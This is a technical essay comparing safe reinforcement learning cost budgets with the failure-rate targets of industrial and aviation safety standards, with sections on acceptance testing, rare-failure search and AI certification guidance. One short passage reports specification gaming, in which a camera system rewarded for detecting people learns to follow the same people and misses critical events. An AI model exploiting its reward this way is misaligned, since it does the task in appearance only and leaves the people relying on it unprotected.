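Developers of learned driving functions have a way to derive a target, but most research on safe reinforcement learning doesn't start from one. It compares algorithms on simulated tasks, customarily with a cost budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode. Converted to an hourly rate, that budget is far above the limit for any SIL.

### Marked zones, vases and a budget of 25

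Many of the tasks go back to OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated environments for robots that learn under constraints. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe 18 tasks with constraints. The robot is a simple point that turns and drives, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged "Doggo". It has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a goal, in a layout that changes with every episode. A step costs 1 if the robot does at least one of these things:

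- It enters a hazard, which is a circle on the floor with no physical effect.
- It touches or moves a vase.
- It touches a pillar or a "gremlin", an object that moves around.
- It presses the wrong button.

Not every task penalises all of these. The suite sets no budget because Ray and colleagues leave that choice to the system's designer. They used a budget of 25 in their own experiments, and other researchers kept that number.

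*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite on newer simulation software and added robots and tasks, including running under a speed limit. In 2026, Tetteh and Fleming still used a budget of 25, as did Tomilin and colleagues.

### The budget as an hourly rate

Ray and colleagues don't give the duration of a step in seconds, but the share of time spent in violation can be calculated without it. The budget of 25 steps out of 1,000 is 2.5 percent of the time, so a policy that uses all of it spends 90 seconds of every hour in violation. If each violation lasts two seconds, that makes 45 violations an hour.

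Other ways of counting do depend on how long a step lasts. The table assumes the warehouse robot's 20 steps per second, so an episode lasts 50 seconds and there are 72 episodes in an hour.

| What counts as one event | Events per hour | Multiple of the robot's target (10⁻⁷) | Multiple of the SIL 1 limit (10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unsafe step | 1,800 | 18 billion | 180 million |
| Each two-second violation | 45 | 450 million | 4.5 million |
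| Each unsafe episode, if one in 40 is unsafe from start to finish | 1.8 | 18 million | 180,000 |

The last row gives the lowest possible count for a policy that uses its whole budget, because a 1,000-step episode can accumulate a cost of at most 1,000. Even this count is 180,000 times the loosest SIL limit.

### How much of the gap is severity?

The benchmark's violations are more frequent than the events in the standards, but also milder. Driving over a marked circle hurts nobody, while a SIL limits dangerous failures. The table does not separate the difference in frequency from the difference in severity.

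At 45 violations an hour, the robot's target allows at most one violation in 450 million to be dangerous, and the SIL 1 limit allows one in 4.5 million. If the circle represents a safety zone around a person, the share of violations that are dangerous is probably much higher. If it were one in 1,000, the budget would still permit dangerous violations at 450,000 times the robot's target rate.

The aviation limits lead to a similar conclusion. A minor failure condition, which may cause no more than some discomfort, has a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Forty-five violations an hour is 45,000 times that limit. Severity can therefore explain several orders of magnitude of the gap, but not all of it unless the circles represent something that hardly matters.

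Ray and colleagues say that practical safety problems in robotics inspired their tasks, but that the tasks don't simulate those problems exactly. A benchmark also has to distinguish between algorithms, and a budget that every algorithm met easily wouldn't help with that. A budget of 25 is fine for such comparisons, but labeling a policy "safe" in a results table for meeting it misleads readers who take the word in its everyday sense.

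The total cost also hides differences in severity within the benchmark, since twenty brief violations can have the same total cost as one long one. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a measure based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode. This measure suits hazards whose harm grows with exposure, such as heat or radiation, but is less useful for collisions, which do most of their damage at first contact.

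### What trained policies achieve

A budget shows only what a policy may do. In the 2019 experiments, many policies did worse. Ray and colleagues compared three constrained algorithms with PPO, which ignores costs. Averaged over the 18 tasks, the results were:

| Algorithm | Return, as a share of PPO's | Cost above budget, as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 24% | 2.6% |
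| TRPO, a relative of PPO, with a multiplier | 33% | 1.8% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% |

The two multiplier methods nearly met the cost budget but lost at least two thirds of the return. CPO kept most of the return but removed less than half of the excess cost.

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) later collected dozens of safe-learning algorithms in one software library, but the budget is still hard to meet. Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on PointGoal1, where the point robot drives to goals among hazards. Four had average costs between 47 and 55, about twice the budget. Only CPO met the budget, with an average cost of 19, but its return was 2.9, while the best policies had returns above 25. Across their three navigation tasks, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget, even for the policy that met it on average.

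GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, consider a problem closer to a safety engineer's, in which a company buys a policy without seeing how it works and wants to know, with stated confidence, that it rarely fails. They trained four algorithms on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and ran each of the 12 policies for 10,000 episodes. They counted an episode as a failure if the robot didn't complete the task or if the total cost exceeded 100.

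They calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure probability from the number of failures. If the true failure probability equaled this bound, they would see that few failures or fewer only 10 percent of the time. They make the bound slightly stricter because they test several noise levels at once. A policy passes if its bound is at most 5 percent.

| Task | PPO with a multiplier: failures (bound) | TRPO with a multiplier: failures (bound) |
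|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" with a speed limit | 80.9% (81.8%) | 0.8% (1.0%) |
| Car driving to goals | 13.7% (14.5%) | 4.6% (5.1%) |
| Point robot driving to goals | 7.8% (8.4%) | 2.9% (3.3%) |

Only two of the 12 policies passed, both trained by TRPO with a multiplier. The six policies trained without constraints failed in 11 to 99.9 percent of episodes. Each algorithm had one training run per task, so the results are better evidence about these policies than about the algorithms.

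The limit of 100 per episode is loose, since the multiplier methods had trained to an average of 25. GS and colleagues also tried other limits while slightly disturbing the robot's observations and actions. For the point robot trained using TRPO with a multiplier, lowering the limit from 100 to 25 raised the average bound from 3.3 to 47.5 percent.

The pass mark of 5 percent is three million times the warehouse robot's budget per delivery. More demanding pass marks would need far more episodes. If N episodes produce no failures, the bound at confidence 1 − δ is

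$$\hat p_{\max}=1-\delta^{1/N}$$

At 90 percent confidence, 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure probability below 5 percent. Showing a probability below 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ would take about 140 million robot deliveries without a failure. The ant trained by TRPO with a multiplier never exceeded the cost limit in its 10,000 undisturbed episodes, but the upper bound on its probability of a safety failure alone is still about 0.045 percent, or 27,000 times the robot's budget.

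### Why a realistic budget is hard to train for

If the engineer takes one of these algorithms, assigns a cost of 1 to each dangerous failure and replaces the budget of 25 with 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, a robot exactly at this limit fails on average once in 60 million deliveries, or 720 billion steps. Tomilin and colleagues trained each policy for 500 million steps, using a benchmark designed to make long training runs practical. The robot would fail on average once in 1,440 such runs.

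Most of the algorithms adjust a Lagrange multiplier μ after each batch of episodes:

$$\mu\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \mu+\eta\,(\hat C-d)\right)$$

Here Ĉ is the average cost in the batch and η sets the size of the adjustment. At the target failure rate, with 1,000 deliveries per batch, Ĉ is zero in all but one batch out of 60,000. Each batch without a failure lowers the multiplier by η × 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, unless it is already zero. A failure raises it by η × 10⁻³, and it then takes 60,000 batches to fall back. The rises and falls would balance in the long run, but no training run lasts that long. Even a policy that fails 100 times too often would average about 600 batches between failures.

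A large multiplier doesn't help either, because it only scales the cost gradient, which measures how changes to the policy affect the expected cost. If every cost in the batch is zero, the usual estimate of that gradient is also zero, so the algorithm has no information about which actions make a failure more likely.

Collecting more data before each update soon becomes impractical. With N deliveries and a failure probability p, the typical relative error of the estimated probability is about 1/√(Np), so an error of 10 percent requires 100/p deliveries, or 6 billion. Pooling data from earlier batches is risky because, as *SteinGate* points out, each update changes the distribution of costs.

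Stricter constraints can fail to keep costs within budget even when violations are common. Tetteh and Fleming did 38 training runs on two navigation tasks with four kinds of stronger constraint, including one that shows the policy its remaining budget. As the constraints tightened, the return fell towards zero, but the worst tenth of episodes on PointGoal1 still had an average cost of about 130 or more. On some running tasks, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget and kept a good return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the methods work when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

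### Charging for near-failures

One remedy is to assign the cost to an event that happens more often than failure. If one intrusion in 10,000 into the half-metre zone around a person leads to a dangerous failure, the engineer can assign a cost of 1 to each intrusion and set the budget at 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, which permits one intrusion in 6,000 deliveries. At that rate, an intrusion would occur about once every six training batches.

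This assumes that the ratio is known and doesn't change. Measuring it directly requires dangerous failures, so the engineer has to rely on a model of how intrusions turn into failures. Training can also change the ratio, just as it can change the share of collisions that are fatal. If a policy learns to avoid the slow, shallow intrusions but not the sudden ones, the share of intrusions that lead to a failure may double to one in 5,000. The policy then fails at twice the permitted rate even though it meets the budget.

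Some failures also happen without earlier near-failures. If a detector misses people lying on the floor, the robot may keep a safe distance from everyone else until it runs over someone lying down.

*SteinGate* uses the whole distribution of episode costs instead of a separate charge. The designer specifies a safe reference distribution p, which states how often an episode should cost nothing, how often it may reach the budget, and how the costs in between should be spread. If q is the distribution under the current policy, then

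$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[h(C)]\le\mathbb{E}_{p}[h(C)]+B\,D(q,p)$$

C is the episode's cost as a fraction of the budget, capped at 1, and h is a function that gives more weight to high costs. D is the Stein discrepancy, a measure of how far q has moved from p, and B is a constant that depends on h and p. The program can estimate D from a sample of episode costs without a formula for q. If the bound exceeds the permitted risk, the program trains only to reduce cost until the bound is low enough again.

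Episodes with costs close to the budget can reveal a problem before violations become common. But the method works only if costs can fall between zero and the limit. If costs can only be 0 or 1, a batch of 1,000 zeros looks the same whether the failure probability is 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁵.

### Searching for rare failures

The engineer can also make failures more frequent in the simulator by choosing difficult starting conditions. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) with a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall over. The typical trained humanoid fell once in 110,000 episodes.

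"Rigorous Agent Evaluation" trains a neural network to predict the failure probability f(x) from the starting condition x, which is the shape of the track or the humanoid's initial posture. The final policy fails too rarely to provide useful training data, so the network learns from data collected with earlier, worse policies in the same training run. To find a failure, the program draws many starting conditions and runs the policy only from the one with the highest predicted risk.

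To estimate the failure probability, the program also needs importance sampling, the same correction as for training on too many hard deliveries:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_X(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i,\qquad q(x)\propto p_X(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

Here p_X is the ordinary distribution of starting conditions, q is the distribution used in the test, and c_i is 1 if episode i fails. If f were exactly right, the square root would give the least noisy estimate. An inaccurate f makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as f is never zero where failures can happen.

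| Episodes needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random starts (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided starts (median) | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure probability within a factor of 3, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure probability within a factor of 3, guided starts | 750 | 15,000 |

Finding one failure became up to thousands of times faster, but estimating the failure probability became only 14 to 34 times faster, because a good estimate has to cover every kind of failure. If the 34-fold speedup also applied to the warehouse robot, a similar estimate at its failure-rate limit would take about 8 million deliveries instead of 280 million.

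The method relies on weaker policies failing in similar ways to the final one. If the final policy has a new kind of failure that the network rates as low risk, most tests will miss it and underestimate the probability of failure. Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starts that had caused failures during training. This often worked for the humanoid but did not help with the car. The car's policy had trained mostly on deliberately difficult tracks. Fewer than 20 of its training tracks could also occur in the test, and none of those had caused a failure.

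The starting condition must also help predict the danger. A humanoid's initial posture largely determines whether it will fall, but conditions at the start of a ten-minute delivery are of little use in predicting who will step out in the eighth minute. The engineer would have to start short episodes just before each encounter, or treat people's movements as part of the starting condition. To use guided starts in training as well, the engineer would have to keep updating the predictor as the policy changes.

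### Setting the budget to zero

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, reject positive budgets for safety-critical tasks because they consider no amount of catastrophic failure acceptable. They accept such budgets for gradual costs such as wear or battery use. In their view, using a positive budget confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting. When they raised the budget of existing methods from 0 to 15, the policies for easier tasks became clearly less safe and earned hardly any more reward.

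A zero budget also avoids most of the conversion problems. If costs can't be negative, their expected sum is zero only if the probability of any violation is zero. Episode length, discounting and the number of steps in a violation then make no difference.

But standard algorithms handle a zero budget badly. An estimated cost can't fall below zero, so a Lagrange multiplier can only rise, and the result depends heavily on its starting value. While a policy is over budget, CPO cuts the cost as fast as it can, which may mean avoiding any situation where a mistake is possible. The warehouse robot might learn never to enter a busy passage instead of learning to stop for people there.

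Each SB-TRPO update must achieve only a fixed share of the largest cost reduction available at that step, 75 percent in the experiments. The rest of the permitted policy change can go towards increasing reward. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for tasks with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version reaches the lowest possible cost and then the highest reward available at that cost.

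The SB-TRPO paper compares its method with ten existing ones on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a cost budget of zero. On the two speed-limit tasks and one circling task, at least 98 percent of SB-TRPO's episodes had no violation. The share was 79 and 71 percent on the two box-pushing tasks, and 68 and 66 percent on the two goal-reaching tasks. Some of the other methods had fewer violations on the goal-reaching tasks, but the safest of them had negative returns.

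Although the budget was zero, the average cost on the goal tasks was 18, not far below the customary budget of 25. At 20 steps a second, a policy that commits violations in 32 percent of its episodes has about 23 unsafe episodes an hour. Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to sparse costs and noisy gradients, and recommend additional safeguards when the policy is in use.

The SB-TRPO argument is strong against a budget of 25 but weaker against one derived from a failure-rate target. Safety standards state a tolerable rate because any useful machine carries some risk. If no policy has zero cost, SB-TRPO is designed to find the lowest cost it can, but that cost could still correspond to more than 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. It could also reduce useful performance to lower a risk already well below the target.

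For training alone, the choice between a budget of zero and one of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ hardly matters, because the difference is undetectable in any ordinary batch. The engineer can train with zero and keep the derived figure for the acceptance test. Without a guided search, passing that test still requires about 140 million failure-free deliveries.

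## What does a failure-rate target require besides the number?

IEC 61508 and the aircraft rules both treat the failure rate as one requirement among several, and for software they rely mainly on the others. The warehouse robot's policy would not satisfy either one just by completing 140 million simulated deliveries without a failure and passing its acceptance test.

### Random and systematic failures

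A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time, as when a component in the robot's scanner wears out. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures can remove it. If the robot's software fails to detect people lying on the floor, every robot with that software has the same fault, including any replacement.

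The calculations for PFH and PFDavg cover random hardware failures. According to the 2025 voting draft from IEC, the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". The standard instead addresses them with requirements, based on industrial experience and judgement, for how engineers specify, design, test and modify a system. A company that meets all the requirements may treat the target failure rate as achieved, even though nobody has calculated how much the software contributes to it.

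These requirements become stricter as the SIL rises. For software, IEC grades the prescribed techniques by systematic capability, a scale from SC 1 to SC 4 of how much confidence the development process justifies. A SIL 3 function normally needs software with SC 3.

The earlier division of the robot's target gave the policy 7.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. An engineer who treated the policy as ordinary software under IEC 61508 would give it no share. The calculated PFH would then be the hardware's 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the policy would have to meet the standard's development requirements instead of a cost budget.

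### Development assurance in aircraft

The FAA similarly distinguishes errors from failures. A mistake in requirements, design or implementation is an error, which can cause a failure but doesn't count as one. Meeting the 10⁻⁹ guideline provides only part of the evidence a design may need. Because the calculations are uncertain, the manufacturer also has to justify the assumptions, data and methods behind them.

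For design errors in complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, which means planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected their errors. Engineers traditionally found design errors by testing a system exhaustively. That can still work for a simple system, but a complex one has too many states to test, and engineers may not be able to list them all. Developers instead check that the requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that it keeps faults from spreading. The worse the possible effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work has to be.

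### Why a trained policy's flaws are systematic

Once training ends, the policy's network is fixed, so its flaws are systematic. How often they cause failures depends on how often the policy encounters situations it mishandles.

If a policy never recognises a person lying on the floor, and someone lies in a robot's path once in a million operating hours, this flaw alone causes 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, ten times the target. In a warehouse where this happens once in 100 million hours, the same flaw causes 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a tenth of the target.

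Systematic failures can also come in clusters. In a fleet of a thousand robots, scanners would wear out at scattered times. But if the staff get new uniforms that the policy doesn't recognise, all the robots become dangerous on the same morning. The average failure rate over the life of the fleet doesn't show this difference.

The usual development requirements are hard to apply to a trained network. The main international guidance on the problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report whose full text appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It describes several difficulties:

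- Developers have no detailed specification to check the network against, because the training data and the loss function take its place.
- In ordinary software, engineers can usually test the countermeasure for each hazard separately. In a trained network, data added to counter one hazard can also change how the network handles another.
- Many established tests rely on a match between the structure of the program and the structure of the problem, which most trained networks lack.

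In reinforcement learning, the reward function, the cost function and the simulator make up much of the specification, and a policy can exploit gaps in them. TR 5469 gives the example of a camera system rewarded for detecting people. It learns to follow the same people around and may miss critical events elsewhere.

### The dispute over failure probabilities

Software-reliability researchers hold that it makes sense to assign a probability of failure to a deterministic program, because its inputs arrive at random. Dong and colleagues measure a classifier by its probability of misclassification per random input. Similarly, a bearing breaks for physical reasons, but engineers call the time of failure random because they can't track all the causes. Dong and colleagues also argue that a network with no errors is rarely achievable, but that every practical application has some acceptable level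 of risk. It is then enough to show that the probability of a violation is below that level.

A policy, like a hardware component, has a failure rate only under particular operating conditions. Engineers state a component's failure rate for a particular temperature and load, and a policy's probability of failure depends on the operational profile as much as on the program.

The stronger objection is that nobody can know the probability well enough. Suppose that tests in a simulator indicate a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per delivery. The engineer also sees a 1 percent chance that the simulator leaves out some important condition, in which case the real figure is 10⁻⁵. The probability that the next delivery contains a failure is then

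$$0.99\times10^{-8}+0.01\times10^{-5}\approx1.1\times10^{-7}$$

This is more than six times the budget, and about 90 percent of it comes from the engineer's guess of 1 percent. Reporting 10⁻⁸ would be false precision. Running more deliveries in the same simulator wouldn't help, because they would all leave out the same condition. Similarly, the FAA does not currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of errors by crews or mechanics.

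A defender of the number can reply that the calculation should include the doubt, as Littlewood and Rushby's bound for two channels does with a separate term for shared doubts. Refusing to state a probability doesn't remove the doubt. Even under IEC 61508, a company that follows all the requirements may claim a software failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour without measuring how often the software fails. Long experience supports this practice for conventional software, but there is much less experience with trained policies.

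The objection is convincing for probabilities near 10⁻⁸ but much weaker for looser targets. About 3,000 failure-free tests can show, with 95 percent confidence, that a policy fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. Allowing for the same doubt about the simulator would raise that bound by only 10⁻⁷. This is another reason to rely on a simple, independent shield for most of the risk reduction that a strict target requires.

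### The true expected cost and an estimate of it

The constraint in a CMDP applies to the true expected cost, which an engineer can only estimate from a finite number of deliveries.

Werling and colleagues describe this situation with two terms from risk analysis. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of events, such as whether a sensor misses the next pedestrian. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how often the sensor misses pedestrians. More test data reduces the epistemic uncertainty but doesn't improve the sensor.

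After 140 million deliveries without a failure, the engineer could report any of these figures:

| Figure | Failure probability per delivery |
|---|---|
| Average cost in the test | 0 |
| Average estimate, starting from a uniform prior | 7.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Upper bound with 90% confidence | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Upper bound with 95% confidence | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Upper bound with 99% confidence | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

With a budget of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, the policy passes at 90 percent confidence and fails at 95 percent. An acceptance test therefore needs a confidence level as well as a budget, and the engineer should choose the level before seeing the results.

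The training budget should also be stricter than the acceptance budget. A policy whose true failure probability equals the acceptance budget has only a 10 percent chance of completing 140 million deliveries without a failure. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, its true failure probability must be at most 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 1/22 of the acceptance budget.

According to TR 5469, statistical testing can give a confidence interval for the maximum error but not a hard upper limit, and the interval is valid only if the test data resemble the data the system encounters in use.

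### What retraining does to an earlier result

The 140 million deliveries are evidence about one policy. Retraining produces a different policy, even if the robot and the warehouse stay the same.

Some of the old evidence would carry over if the two policies behaved identically in most deliveries. Imagine running both under the same conditions, with the same people making the same movements, and let ε be the share of deliveries in which the robot's behaviour differs. Then

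$$P(\text{new fails})\le P(\text{old fails})+\varepsilon\,P(\text{new fails}\mid\text{behaviour differs})$$

Suppose ε is 1 percent and the engineer gives each term half of the budget. The new policy may then fail in at most 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ of the deliveries in which its behaviour differs from the old policy's. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 3.6 million such deliveries without a failure. Showing with the same confidence that the old policy stays within its half also takes 360 million failure-free deliveries. Together, the two results show with at least 90 percent confidence that the new policy meets the budget.

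That saving is plausible for a conventional software patch that changes one rule. Retraining usually changes weights throughout the network, so nearly every command may change a little. A small difference in the first second can put the robot in a different place a minute later, where it meets different people. In that case ε is close to 1, and the old record provides almost no guarantee for the new policy.

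Repeated testing raises the chance that a policy passes by luck. An engineer whose policy fails will probably retrain it and test again. If ten successive policies all have a failure probability exactly equal to the budget, each has a 10 percent chance of passing a test at 90 percent confidence. The chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, so reporting 90 percent confidence for the one that passed would be misleading. To allow for ten attempts, the engineer could require 99 percent confidence each time, which takes about 280 million failure-free deliveries per test.

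TR 5469 recommends planning for updates from the earliest stages of design, because changing software in a safety system takes significant work. IEC's list of changes for the third edition of IEC 61508's software part includes new requirements on regression testing, in which developers repeat earlier tests after a change. For a trained policy, rerunning old test cases would show whether known problems have returned, but it would provide a new failure rate only if the cases followed the operational profile.

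### Current guidance on AI

None of the current guidance on AI in industrial or aircraft safety appears to set a numerical failure rate for a learned component. TR 5469 comes closest. It describes a process for developers who cannot prove that a function is correct. They derive an acceptable failure rate from the goals for the whole system, justify it, and then calculate the test size from that rate and a chosen confidence level. The robot's budget follows the same order of steps, but TR 5469 leaves the figures to the developer.

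*Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical report published by ISO and IEC in January 2024, gives an example of a scheme that sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. The code libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

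The scheme also considers what the technology does in the system. Applied to the warehouse robot, three of its usage levels would look like this:

| Role of the learned policy | Usage level | May it keep learning in operation? |
|---|---|---|
| It decides when to stop for a person | A1 | No |
| A separate safety device stops the robot, but the policy affects how often it must do so | C | No |
| It is isolated from every safety function and cannot affect them | D | Yes |

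Level C covers only AI techniques whose failure isn't critical to keeping the risk acceptable. The report's example is a technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system, so a policy behind a shield seems to fit. But if the safety calculation depends on the policy needing intervention at most once in 100,000 hours, the policy may not qualify.

The revision of IEC 61508 uses the same three classes. Under the voting draft of Part 1, the standard applies directly to Class I software, but applies to Class II only together with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, the draft extends the concept of a SIL only to the hardware that runs the software. The draft scope of Part 3 also mentions Classes II and III but doesn't make clear what applies to them. The final votes on both parts closed on 13 November 2026.

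TS 22440 has three parts. Part 1 sets requirements for AI used in safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and for AI used to develop safety functions, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 contains examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists it as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Part 1 matters most for a neural network that performs a safety function, because the IEC draft depends on it for Class II.

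Machine learning conflicts with the aviation practice of tracing each piece of software back to a requirement, because developers infer machine-learned functions from data instead of coding them from requirements (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025, *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). A joint committee of SAE International (an engineering society) and EUROCAE (a European aviation standards body) has worked on the problem since 2019. It published a statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), and is now writing a process standard for aircraft equipment that uses machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

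EUROCAE opened the draft for consultation in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International (2025) expected to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE has since listed a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA has published the results of a two-year research project on "learning assurance", which looked for concrete ways to show that a machine-learning application complies with aviation rules.
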